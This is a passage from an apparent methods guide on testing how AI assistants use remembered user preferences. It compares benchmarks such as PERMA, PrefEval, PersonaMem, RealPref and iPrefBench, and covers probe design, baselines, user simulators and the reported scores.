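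The prompt for simulated conversations goes further. It describes the assistant as focused on personalised interactions, with the goal of giving complete answers by "actively integrating the user's preferences from your memory". The part about preferences is in bold. This is effectively a reminder, and every assistant in the conversation test received it. PERMA has no version without it, so the results can't show how much difference the reminder makes.

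PERMA still tests initiative, but only in the memory system. The system uses the request to search its store before the reply model reads the instruction to use preferences. For the hotel in Rome, it has to return the user's favourite chains in response to a question that doesn't mention them. PERMA doesn't test whether the reply model would use those preferences without being told to.

This is a reasonable design for comparing memory systems, which was Liu and colleagues' main aim. The strong instruction makes differences in retrieval easier to see, because good and bad retrieval would have led to similar replies if GPT-4o-mini, which wrote all the replies, had often ignored what the systems retrieved. But the scores are probably higher than the same assistants would achieve with a neutral prompt. Even with the instruction, the first reply was satisfactory in only 55% of conversations about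 a single area when the assistant used the best memory system.

Liu and colleagues print the text that one memory system, Memobase, returned for the hotel request. It begins by telling the model "do not actively mention those memories" unless the user's query is relevant. PERMA's conversation prompt tells the model to integrate preferences actively, so adding Memobase's text gives the model conflicting instructions.

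The two instructions don't strictly conflict. A preference for certain chains is relevant to a hotel request, and an assistant can recommend a Hyatt without mentioning that it remembers the user's taste. But a cautious model might read the second instruction as a reason to ignore the preference. There is little sign that this happened often. Memobase had the highest rate of satisfactory first replies among the seven setups on requests that covered several areas, at 33%. Running Memobase again without its opening line would test this directly.

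The same line would be sensible in a real product, because users don't want an assistant to bring up their bus pass when they ask about a recipe. The line also shows that a tester can't find every instruction by reading the benchmark's own prompt template, because some of the wording comes with the memories.

The prompts discussed here give the model very different amounts of help:

| Prompt | What the model learns from the wording |
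|---|---|
| PrefEval, zero-shot | Nothing beyond the conversation and the request |
| PERMA, multiple choice | The answer depends on the user's history |
| PERMA, conversation | It should actively use the user's preferences |
| PrefEval and RealPref, reminder | A preference exists, and the answer should fit it |
| Memobase's opening line | It should not raise memories unless they are relevant |

Only PrefEval's zero-shot condition and the equivalent condition in RealPref measure whether the model that writes the reply applies preferences without being reminded. PERMA is closer to a reminder condition, so a reader who treats its scores as comparable to zero-shot scores will overestimate how much assistants use preferences unprompted.

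### A procedure for testing with and without reminders

1. **Run every probe twice.** Use the same history, request and settings, and add a reminder to only one version. Keep its wording and position fixed. Because models can answer differently each time, repeat both versions several times before drawing conclusions about a single probe.

2. **Compare the results probe by probe.** If the assistant passes only with the reminder, the likely problem is initiative. If it fails both ways, the preference may be missing from its input, or the model may be unable to infer or follow it. If it passes only without the reminder, check whether the reminder led it to invent a preference or refuse to answer. Where many probes fail both ways, try self-critique as well, since Llama 3 70B did far better with it than with a reminder.

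3. **Separate the reminder from retrieval.** A test of RAG or a memory system needs four versions: with and without retrieval, and with and without the reminder. The text that introduces the retrieved memories should be neutral in the versions without a reminder. A plain heading such as "Earlier conversations" is enough.

4. **Publish everything the model received.** This includes the system prompt, the headings, any text that the memory system added, and the instructions about the format of the answer. Save the final assembled prompt for at least a few probes, because a template won't show lines like Memobase's. Searching these prompts for words such as "memory", "preference" and "personalised" will catch most accidental hints.

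5. **Use the product's own prompt to judge a product.** If an assistant's standing instructions already say to consider the user's preferences, its users benefit from that reminder, and removing it would make the product look worse than it is. If the instructions tell the assistant to hold back, adding a test prompt like PERMA's would make it look better. A second run with neutral instructions can then show how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the prompt. Developers change these prompts, so record the version and date, and repeat the test after each change.

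## Building and checking one-shot multiple-choice probes

The hard part of building a one-shot multiple-choice probe is writing the options. If the wrong options look wrong even to someone who doesn't know the user, an assistant without access to the user's history will still score well.

### Four options

PrefEval's multiple-choice version and PersonaMem both offer four replies to each request, only one of which suits the user. PersonaMem's users change over time, so Jiang and colleagues built its wrong options from outdated or irrelevant information. If a pizza lover develops a gluten allergy, an outdated option might suggest the old favourite pizzeria, and an irrelevant one might mention the user's taste in music. An assistant that picks the pizzeria probably registered the original preference but missed the change, while one that picks the music option probably failed to find the right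 memory.

PersonaMem gives the model the four options in random order. The model picks one and briefly explains its choice. It also gets the user's name, age, gender identity, racial identity and occupation. These details could help it guess, so a no-memory run should keep them and remove only the conversations.

Jiang and colleagues dropped every question that a model could answer correctly without the conversations. A stronger model may still guess answers that the filtering model could not. They also had three people check 90 questions, and these people agreed that the keyed reply was the best in 90% of cases. A perfect assistant might therefore score no more than about 90%.

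### PERMA's eight options

Liu and colleagues built PERMA's options from three yes-or-no properties:

- **Task completed:** The reply gives the user what they asked for. A reply without this property sounds relevant and mentions things from the history, but doesn't finish the job.
- **Preference respected:** The reply relies on facts that appear in the history. A reply without this property stays on the right kind of preference but adds details that the user never gave.
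- **Answer given with confidence:** The reply expresses no doubt. A reply without this property ends by suggesting that a better answer may exist.

The three properties combine in eight ways, and only the reply that has all three counts as correct. The table applies these rules to the request for a hotel in Rome. The wording of the replies is illustrative. The invented detail is butler service, which the user never mentioned.

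| Reply | Task completed | Preference respected | Confident | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the InterContinental in central Rome. It belongs to one of your preferred chains and has a gym and a bar. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| The same recommendation, then: "I don't know Rome's hotels well, so there may be a better one." | Yes | Yes | No | The assistant used the right memories but favoured a cautious reply |
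| Try the InterContinental in central Rome. It has the butler service you always insist on. | Yes | No | Yes | It didn't check the detail against the history |
| The butler-service recommendation, then the same doubt | Yes | No | No | It accepted the invented detail and the doubt |
| You prefer Radisson, Hyatt and InterContinental hotels in the city centre, with a gym and a bar. | No | Yes | Yes | It mistook recalling preferences for helping |
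| The same list, then: "I'm not sure which hotel in Rome would suit you." | No | Yes | No | It recognised the preferences and settled for no answer |
| You always insist on butler service, so choose a hotel in Rome that offers it. | No | No | Yes | It missed both the invention and the lack of a recommendation |
| You asked about Istanbul and Tel Aviv and insist on butler service, but I'm not sure what would suit you in Rome. | No | No | No | The mass of detail from the history may have attracted it |

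PERMA uses "preference not respected" in an unusual sense. In the New Orleans example, an assistant fails by recommending jazz clubs as it would to anyone. In PERMA, a reply that recommends the user's favourite chain can still fail on this property because it contains an invented detail. None of the eight options is the generic list of popular hotels that an inattentive assistant would write. PERMA's multiple-choice test therefore measures whether a model can tell real memories from invented ones, and it can't detect when a model doesn't think of the user's preferences at all.

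A correct but hedged answer also counts as wrong, which is harsh when the doubt is justified. The user in this example had recently asked for boutique hotels, so an assistant could reasonably recommend a chain while admitting there may be a better choice. Testers can allow for this by counting how often the assistant's choices have each property, such as completing the task or respecting the preference. An assistant that picks the correct reply on 80 of 100 probes and the hedged version on another 10 has done both on 90.

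The definitions also overlap. In Liu and colleagues' instructions, a confident reply completes the task definitively, and a hedged reply completes the task and then expresses doubt. Neither definition fits the four replies that leave the task unfinished, so the language model that writes the options has to improvise, which makes choices among those four harder to interpret.

### Why chance is the wrong baseline

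A language model can beat random guessing without knowing anything about the user, by ruling out some of the options. Random guessing would score 25% with four options and 12.5% with eight. In PERMA, which has eight, a model can reject the four replies that don't answer the request and the two that express doubt, then score 50% by guessing between the remaining two.

An experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, came close to this figure. In *RPMem*, a paper on a new memory system, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the model on PERMA's questions with and without the history. On requests that covered several areas, the model chose correctly 54.6% of the time without the history and 70.0% of the time with the full, noisy history. Reading the history seems to add 57 points when compared with the 12.5% chance level, but only 15 when compared with the no-history run.

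The choice of baseline can change whether a memory system seems to help. On the same questions, Qwen3-8B scored 42.1% with memories from Mem0 and 40.2% with memories from LightMem, another memory system. Both scores are far above chance, but the model scored 12 to 14 points higher with no memories. This may be because partial memories make the wrong options look familiar, since those options are full of details on the same topics. The comparison used about 157 questions, so the gaps are suggestive rather than conclusive.

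PrefEval's four-option questions have the same problem. Without any history, Qwen3-8B got 39.8% of them right. With a full history that included 70 turns of unrelated conversation, it got 45.0%, and when the researchers supplied the correct preference directly, it got 80.7%. A simple formula puts these three numbers together:

share of possible gain = (score − no-history score) ÷ (ceiling − no-history score)

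Here the result is (45.0 − 39.8) ÷ (80.7 − 39.8), so reading the whole conversation gave the model only about 13% of the benefit it could have had from knowing the preference. Comparing its score with 25% would not have shown this.

### PERMA's Type 1 probes

The first of PERMA's three checkpoints is a control for guessing, and Liu and colleagues call its questions Type 1 probes. For example, the user asks for a hotel in Rome before ever discussing hotels, so a correct choice can only come from the options or the model's default habits.

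Liu and colleagues chart Type 1 accuracy as their baseline, and their published totals imply that it is high for strong models. PERMA has 141 questions about a single area, and the reported percentages fit a total of 423 probes, or 141 at each of three checkpoints. Kimi K2.5 answered 88.2% of these correctly, or 373. Even if it got all 282 probes at the two later checkpoints right, it must have answered at least 91 of the 141 Type 1 probes correctly, or 65%. The same arithmetic gives a minimum of 61% for Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

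These minimums assume that a Type 1 prompt contained only the conversations before that point, as the design requires. If so, PERMA's headline accuracy includes questions that no memory could have helped answer. A tester should report accuracy separately for each checkpoint.

The advantage of a Type 1 probe over deleting the history is that it keeps the memory system and any earlier conversations on other topics in place. Its weakness is that the hedged options make more sense at this stage, because an assistant that knows nothing about the user's taste in hotels is right to say that there may be a better one. If it chooses the hedged reply at Type 1 and the confident one later, its score rises even if it could have picked out the right hotel from the start. Recording which wrong options it chose at Type 1 will reveal this.

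### The odd one out

Models can also spot the correct answer because it differs from the others. *Towards Natural Personalization* illustrates this with the RealPref user who dislikes gym routines and would rather go dancing. The user asks for ways to stay active, and the options are to join community dance events, take gym classes several nights a week, follow a daily workout programme at home, or stick to a weightlifting schedule. Three options involve a fixed routine and one doesn't, so a model can pick out the dancing without knowing anything about the user.

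RealPref's strict rules required each option to be a single sensible sentence that answered the request without repeating or explaining the preference. But if a user dislikes something, every wrong option has to include the disliked thing, so the wrong options share a feature.

RealPref tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on its multiple-choice questions without showing it any conversations. The model chose correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. RealPref then turned the same material into true-or-false questions, which ask whether one option would suit the user. Each request had one version with the correct option and one with a wrong option, so chance was 50%. Without the conversations, the model scored 54.6%.

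True-or-false questions prevent the model from comparing options, so the team concludes that they measure preference following better. However, they don't leave more room for memory to improve the score. When the model saw only the conversations that revealed the preference, it scored 96–97% on multiple choice and 95–97% on true-or-false. In both formats, those conversations added about 40 points. The main practical benefit of true-or-false questions is that the model scores close to chance without any history, so readers are less likely to mistake guessing for memory.

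On true-or-false questions, a model that agrees with every suggestion will score 50%. Testers should therefore report how often the model accepts correct options and how often it rejects wrong ones. They can also give credit only when it does both for the same request.

PersonaMem also has a second version that stops a model from comparing options by never showing it the four replies together. Jiang and colleagues scored each reply separately by how likely the model was to write it, adjusted for length, and counted the most likely one as the model's choice. But that reply may still be one the model would give to anyone, and most commercial models don't provide the probabilities this method needs.

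A tester can address both problems by giving the same options to two users with different preferences. In one RealPref request, the user asks where to stay in Japan, and the options are a smart hotel in Tokyo, a traditional inn in Kyoto, a capsule hotel, and a Western-style hotel with a rooftop bar. The inn is correct for a user who wants cultural authenticity. The tester can add a second user who likes to end the day in a rooftop bar. A model that always picks the same option, either because the inn stands out or because the model recommends inns to everyone, will be wrong for at least one of them.

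### Where scores stand

In early 2025, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 led on PersonaMem, answering around 52% of its questions correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 43%. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had no advantage. All of these models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Later results reported as PersonaMem scores may come from a different kind of test. In *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write their own replies to PersonaMem's requests. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 21% with a history of about 32,000 tokens. This score can't be compared with the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, because the replies were free-form.

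PersonaMem-v2 is a sequel that focuses on preferences users reveal indirectly. Zhao, Cao and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the benchmark's 5,000 test questions, with histories of about 32,000 tokens. The model scored 31.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the training questions and 40.2% with RPMem, which stores a user's history as small adjustments to the model's weights. The questions are hard for a model of this size, but these results don't show how the leading models would do.

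Models have much less room to improve on PERMA. With the full history, Kimi K2.5 chose correctly on 95.5% of requests that covered several areas, close to the human experts' 97.75%. Several models did better on these requests than on those about a single area, but Llama 3.3 70B did worse, with 68.2% compared to 81.8%. The test can still identify weak models but can no longer separate the strongest ones well.

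Smaller models are catching up too. Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% on PERMA with the full history and 85.5% with RPMem. Zhao, Cao and colleagues also adapted RPMem to four other models, which averaged 89.6%. Part of RPMem was trained on the answers to other users' PERMA questions, so it may have learned what a correct option looks like. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers reached only about 60%.

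### A checklist for multiple-choice probes

1. **Run every question without the history.** Use the strongest model in the test, since it will be the best at guessing. Repeat the run with the options in several orders, and rewrite or drop any question that the model gets right every time. Publish the no-history score for the questions that remain, next to the main results.

2. **Shuffle the options.** A model may favour a particular letter, and a fixed answer position would let it succeed without reading. PERMA's instructions for writing options always put the correct reply under A, so anyone who reuses them has to shuffle afterwards. Give every assistant the same shuffled order, then repeat the test with a different one.

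3. **Match length and detail.** In PERMA's scheme, a hedge makes a reply longer and an unfinished task can make it shorter. Try simple rules on the finished set, such as always choosing the longest option or the one with the most proper names. If a rule like this beats chance by a clear margin, rewrite the options.

4. **Measure a human ceiling.** Give people the conversations that reveal the preference and ask them to choose. Where they disagree with the answer key, check whether another option is just as good. Then give a second group the options alone. If they also find the right answer, the question doesn't test memory.

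## Running the test with a simulated user

A conversation with a user simulator tests the replies an assistant writes itself, which are the ones users see. A multiple-choice probe only shows whether the assistant can recognise a good reply.

The meaning of the results depends on how the simulator behaves. PERMA's simulator points out whatever is wrong with a reply, which shows how much work users have to do when an assistant forgets their preferences. Other simulators volunteer nothing until the assistant asks, which shows whether it notices that it is missing information.

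### PERMA's loop, step by step

Each conversation starts with one of PERMA's requests, such as the one for a hotel in Rome. The memory system searches its store, and GPT-4o-mini writes a reply using what the search returned. The simulator then reads the reply. Liu and colleagues give the simulator:

- the user's profile, such as their age and country
- the user's preferences
- the past conversations on the topic
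- a description of the task, its goal and the exact request
- the current conversation so far

The simulator therefore knows what the user wants from the start, while the assistant has to get this from memory.

The simulator's instructions stress that it is the user and not an assistant. Without this reminder, a language model might slip back into its usual role and start recommending hotels itself. Each of the simulator's messages can be one to three sentences long.

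After every reply, the simulator checks whether the reply gives the user what they asked for and fits their preferences. If it does both, the simulator must immediately output a fixed word that ends the conversation. Otherwise the simulator writes a short correction or adds some information, and the assistant tries again. The conversation stops after ten turns if no reply has met both conditions.

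The simulator must not add new requests once the task is done. Without this rule, it might ask for a restaurant near the hotel, and an assistant that had succeeded straight away would seem to have needed several turns.

The assistant has its own instructions to build on the user's latest feedback, deliver a finished result, and avoid unnecessary follow-up questions. The last instruction makes sense when the answer is in memory, but it also discourages the assistant from asking when the answer isn't there.

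The simulator also judges the assistant, since a conversation counts as a success when the simulator decides to end it. If its standard is too low, every score goes up. A tester can check for this by having people mark a sample of the finished conversations without seeing the simulator's decision. The tester needs a separate check for whether the simulator's messages resemble those of real users.

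### The hotel in Rome, in two turns

The memories in this example come from PERMA, but the replies are invented.

Suppose the assistant uses Supermemory, which returned notes about Istanbul, nightlife and a trip to Italy, but none about hotel chains. The assistant might recommend a luxurious independent hotel close to Rome's bars. This does what the user asked, but the user prefers Radisson, Hyatt and InterContinental hotels and likes a pool. The simulator might reply that the hotel sounds lovely, but that it would prefer one of those chains, ideally with a pool.

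The assistant now recommends an InterContinental with a pool, and the simulator ends the conversation. PERMA records a failure on the first turn and a success within two turns.

An assistant with no long-term memory of the user could have written the second reply, because the correction contained the preferences. MemOS, by contrast, retrieved the three chains and the amenities, so the same language model could have recommended the InterContinental in its first reply.

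The number of turns also depends on how many preferences the simulator mentions in each correction. If it mentions only the chains, the next reply may suggest a hotel without a pool and need another correction. If it lists every preference at once, two turns will nearly always be enough. PERMA's instructions call for a concise correction but don't specify how many preferences it should cover. A tester can make the count more consistent by having the simulator raise one unmet preference at a time.

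This user had also asked for boutique hotels, so even a careful simulator might accept a boutique hotel in one run and reject it in the next. Repeating the conversation several times will show how often this happens.

### What the turn-based measures show

PERMA has four measures of how a conversation went:

- **First-turn success:** the share of conversations that the simulator ended after the first reply.
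- **Success within two turns:** the share that it ended after the first or second reply.
- **Completion:** the share that it ended within the ten-turn limit.
- **User tokens:** the average amount of text that the simulator wrote, as a measure of the user's effort.

Only first-turn success measures whether the assistant used a preference before the user brought it up. In PERMA, even the first turn is not fully unprompted, because the assistant has instructions to use the preferences in its memory. By the second turn, the simulator has usually told the assistant what was missing, so success mostly shows that the assistant can follow a new instruction. That ability still matters to users, who will put up with one correction more readily than five.

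User tokens are harder to interpret, because a few long conversations can account for most of the average. With MemOS, about 67 of the 423 conversations never succeeded. If the simulator wrote nine 30-token corrections in each of these, those corrections alone would account for about 43 of the 60.7 tokens in the overall average. A tester should therefore report user tokens separately for successful and unsuccessful conversations.

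### PERMA's results for single-area requests

The table shows the results for requests about a single area, using the histories without added noise.

| Memory arrangement | First-turn success | Success within two turns | Completion | User tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 54.8% | 80.1% | 84.2% | 60.7 |
| LightMem | 53.2% | 81.3% | 79.4% | 62.3 |
| EverMemOS | 50.8% | 79.0% | 84.6% | 60.0 |
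| Memobase | 50.4% | 83.0% | 80.4% | 59.2 |
| Supermemory | 50.1% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 65.9 |
| Mem0 | 47.5% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 69.4 |
| RAG | 46.1% | 79.7% | 83.0% | 61.9 |

The percentages fit a total of 423 conversations, the same number as in the multiple-choice test. With MemOS, the first reply was good enough in 232 of them. After one correction, the second reply succeeded in another 107, but further corrections over the remaining eight turns added only 17.

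The memory systems also differ more in first-turn success, which ranges over nearly nine percentage points, than in success within two turns, which ranges over less than six. After a failed first reply, the second reply succeeded 56% of the time with MemOS, 62% with RAG and 66% with Memobase. Liu and colleagues take the strong second-turn results of Memobase and LightMem as a sign that these systems' memories help an assistant recover, but the user's correction supplies much of what the assistant needs, whatever is in memory. MemOS may also have recovered less often because it had already succeeded at the easier requests, leaving harder ones for the second turn.

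Small differences in the table mean little. MemOS beat LightMem by seven conversations on the first turn, and all 423 conversations come from ten users. PERMA ran its simulated conversations only with RAG and memory systems, not with models that read the full history, so the table can't show whether a memory system leads to better first replies than the whole history would.

The first-turn figures probably understate how well these assistants use what they remember. As in the multiple-choice test, the total implies that a third of the conversations took place at PERMA's first checkpoint, where an assistant could succeed only by luck. If MemOS had failed in all 141 of those conversations, its success rate at the two later checkpoints would be 82%. Its real rate there is probably between 55% and 82%, since Liu and colleagues report that memory systems did better at the later checkpoints.

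### Two figures that can't both be right

In the table, Memobase succeeded within two turns in 83.0% of conversations but completed only 80.4% within ten. LightMem's figures are 81.3% and 79.4%. This is impossible if both columns count the same thing, because a conversation that succeeds by the second turn has also succeeded by the tenth. The gaps are about 11 conversations for Memobase and eight for LightMem.

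A single typo is unlikely to be the cause, because the same problem appears in the results for histories with added noise. There, Memobase scored 78.7% within two turns and 78.5% for completion, and Supermemory scored 81.1% and 80.6%.

The paper defines completion as the share of tasks that end successfully within the limit, which doesn't explain the difference. The two columns may come from separate runs, or a second check may have rejected some conversations that the simulator had accepted. A count may also have left out conversations that crashed. PERMA's code is public, so anyone repeating the test can see how each figure is calculated. They should also save the turn on which each conversation ended and calculate all three success rates from that record.

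Comparing the two-turn and completion figures is risky until someone finds the reason for the contradiction. The first-turn success figure would also be wrong if the code counts turns incorrectly, though the contradiction doesn't directly involve that figure.

### A simulator that answers only when asked

PERMA's simulator provides the missing information without being asked, so the assistant never has to notice that anything is missing. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removes this help by using a simulator that answers the assistant's questions but says nothing else about what the user wants.

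The benchmark has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. All of the tasks involve one invented user, Jordan Avery. The assistant reads a log of 3,051 past events, such as restaurant bookings, messages and workouts, then carries out a request by tapping, typing and swiping. It can also ask the user a question at any point.

Every request leaves out some details. Ning and colleagues label each missing detail as inferable if the log contains the answer, or ask-only if only the user knows it. In their main example, the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow." The assistant can find the restaurant in past bookings, so it shouldn't ask which one. The log can't show what time the user wants to eat or how many people are coming, so the assistant should ask about both.

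The word "usual" cues the assistant to look at the user's history, so this is not an uncued task. In another of the paper's examples, which is closer to uncued, a user wants to buy a game controller and the assistant has to choose one that works with the console the user owns.

Human experts checked the source of every missing detail, because partial evidence in the log would make it unclear whether the assistant should ask. Where the evidence for an inferable detail was weak or mixed, they changed the log to support a single answer. For ask-only details, they tried to choose values that differed from the app's default settings, so that an assistant couldn't easily succeed by accepting the default. These changes make scoring fairer, but they also make the simulated user's habits clearer than a real person's would be.

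An LLM judge then scores both the result and the questions. For the result, it checks whether the assistant carried out the required actions, such as making a booking, and whether each choice matched what the user wanted. A task succeeds only if everything is right. For the questions, there are two measures:

recall = ask-only details that the assistant asked about ÷ all ask-only details

precision = ask-only details that the assistant asked about ÷ all pieces of information it requested

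In the restaurant example, an assistant that asks for the restaurant, the time and the number of people has a recall of 2/2 and a precision of 2/3. If it asks only for the time, its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1/1. Repeating a question lowers precision because the second request yields nothing new. For the benchmark as a whole, each formula uses the totals from all tasks.

Ning and colleagues tested seven models:

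| Model | Tasks fully correct | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Recall of questions | Precision of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
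| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out actions on the phone, but it got fewer than half of the tasks fully right, mainly because it often made the wrong choices for this user.

All seven models asked too little. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 113 details that a model could learn only by asking. Claude Opus 5 asked about 50 of them. It made 76 requests for information, so 26 were unnecessary or repeated. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about only 12 of the 113 details.

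The scores for inferable details come closest here to measuring how well a model uses what it knows about the user. An assistant could raise this score by asking about things it should have remembered, but Claude Opus 5 made at most 26 such requests, and the benchmark has about 257 criteria for inferable details. Most of the model's 76.3% score must therefore have come from the log or from guessing.

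A tester should also check whether the assistant asked about ask-only details, because a correct answer may be a guess. Kimi K3 got 39.3% of these details right but asked about only 15.9% of them. The two figures use different kinds of average, so they can't be compared exactly, but the gap suggests that some guesses were correct. If an assistant guesses the right dinner time once, the user can't rely on it to guess correctly again.

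Ning and colleagues also added a separate stage for clarifying the request. The models then asked more questions and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary. Like PrefEval's reminder, the extra stage means the assistant doesn't need to take the initiative, so testers should leave it out if they want to know whether an assistant asks on its own.

iPrefBench's main limitation is that it has a single user. If a model's default choices happen to match Jordan Avery's preferences, its score for inferable details will be too high on many tasks at once. The benchmark also gives the models the whole log, so it doesn't test memory systems.

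### Longer relationships and first meetings

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more users over a longer period. It has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. Each user makes a series of requests involving deliveries, local shops and restaurants, or travel, and the assistant has 66 software tools for carrying them out.

Between requests, the assistant receives new conversations and records of what the user browsed, ordered, reviewed or searched for. Some of this material reveals preferences, and some is irrelevant or misleading. Preferences can also appear, change or lapse during the test.

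Some preferences depend on circumstances that the assistant has to find out. For instance, a user might like to eat outdoors in warm weather and prefer somewhere quiet when their parents are visiting. The assistant can look up the weather, but it would have to ask who is coming to dinner, and it needs to remember the preference to know to ask that.

Chen and colleagues ran each task four times. With the full history and no extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 45.6% of runs. It completed 65.2% of tasks at least once, but only 26.7% all four times. An assistant may therefore take someone's stomach condition into account one day and ignore it the next, and a test with one run per task would not reveal this inconsistency.

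The benchmark also compares the full history with two kinds of memory. In one, the model writes and updates its own notes about the user. In the other, software retrieves past interactions. Notes raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average from 14.0% to 23.1% and o4-mini's from 21.0% to 27.0%, but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to 42.7%. This partly supports the earlier suggestion that short summaries help weak models most. Results for models in the middle of the range are less consistent. Notes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average from 33.1% to 37.8% but lowered that of GLM-4.5 with reasoning from 36.4% to 31.1%.

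VitaBench 2.0 is less useful for distinguishing what an assistant remembers from what it learns by asking. Its overall score also depends on using the tools correctly, so a failed delivery order may have nothing to do with preferences. Ning and colleagues add that it doesn't label which missing details are in the history and which only the user can supply. A tester therefore can't tell whether the assistant needed to ask a particular question.

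Two benchmarks from 2025 give the assistant no history. In *UserBench*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models plan trips for simulated users who start with vague goals and gradually reveal their preferences. On average, the models' answers met all of a user's wishes only 20% of the time. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by actively engaging with the user.

*Personalized Reasoning* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefDisco, which turns benchmark questions into conversations with simulated users. Each user cares about only a few features of an answer, such as how much expertise it assumes, and the assistant has to find out which. Across 21 models and ten tasks, 29% of personalised answers suited the user less well than a generic answer did.

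These two tests measure how well an assistant gets to know a new user. An assistant could do well on both and forget everything by the next conversation. The tests are still useful for testing memory because they cover cases where the assistant is right to ask.

### Telling remembering from asking

A question can be helpful or a sign of forgetting, depending on what the user has already said. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Rome and the assistant asks which chains they like. If the user has never discussed hotels, this is a good question, and better than recommending a hotel at random. If the user named three favourite chains last month, the question makes them repeat themselves.

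PERMA doesn't distinguish these cases. At its first checkpoint, asking would be the best response, but it counts as a failed first turn, just like a poor recommendation, because a question doesn't complete the task. At the later checkpoints, an assistant that asks about the chains gets the same score as one that confidently recommends the wrong hotel, even though the first has at least identified chains as possibly relevant.

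To separate the two, a tester can label each detail in the same way as iPrefBench and record what the assistant did about it:

| | Gets it right without asking | Asks the user | Ignores it or assumes something wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The user revealed it earlier** | Success: the assistant used its memory | Failure: the user has to repeat themselves | Failure: the assistant didn't use its memory |
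| **The user never revealed it** | A lucky guess | Success: the assistant noticed the gap | Failure: the assistant made an unsupported assumption |

Each label should apply to a single detail, not a whole reply. An assistant may recommend an InterContinental unprompted and ask about the user's budget in the same message. It has applied the user's remembered preference for that hotel chain, and it was also right to ask about the budget if the user had never mentioned one.

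The clearest comparison tests the same request before and after the user reveals the preference, and measures how often the assistant asks about it in each case. An assistant that asks about hotel chains in 80% of the early conversations and 10% of the later ones is adapting to what it knows. If it asks in 80% of both, it is asking out of habit, and if it never asks, it is habitually guessing. Either habit would be correct in half of the conversations, so a single average would hide the problem.

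iPrefBench's precision doesn't quite provide this, because it treats a question about something in the log in the same way as an irrelevant or repeated question. For a test of memory, it is better to report separately how many of the details that the user had already revealed the assistant asked about.

The simulated user should answer questions but not volunteer anything until the assistant has given its first full recommendation. After that, the simulated user can start correcting the assistant, as PERMA's does. The tester can then learn from one conversation both whether the assistant knew when to ask and how much correction it needed when it got something wrong. The assistant's instructions should neither encourage nor discourage asking questions.

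Some questions show that the assistant remembers. The user who likes three hotel chains had also asked for boutique hotels in September. An assistant might ask, "Would you like one of your usual chains in Rome, or a boutique hotel this time?" The user needs a moment to answer, but the question uses both memories and resolves a real uncertainty. Counting it as a failure would reward an assistant for picking one of the two at random. A tester should put such questions in their own category, and accept them only where people who have read the history agree that it leaves the answer open.

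## Checking the simulated user against real people

When a language model plays the user, a test's results depend on how closely the model's messages and decisions resemble a person's. Two studies from 2026 measured this by giving the same tasks to simulators and to people. Both used tau-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI customer service agent handles orders or flight bookings. The customer follows written instructions, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's records. Neither study tests remembered preferences, because the agent has had no earlier conversations with the customer.

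### Shoppers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, the team had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success levels, from zero out of five to five out of five. The simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was 50% by design.

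The study's main measure is calibration error, which is the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator, averaged over the six levels. Levels with more human conversations count more toward the average. An error of zero would mean that the two success rates matched at every level.

For US participants, the agent's success rate was 45.2% and the calibration error was 15.1 points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks that succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator. The gap for the always-failed tasks may be partly due to chance, because an agent that normally completes a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row.

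The errors also varied between groups. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3. Among people over 55, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The study recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and only Black speakers of AAVE, so other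 differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap.

The overall average of 50.6% almost matches the simulator's 50%, even though the simulator was wrong by nearly 12 points at a typical difficulty level. A tester who compared only these averages would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

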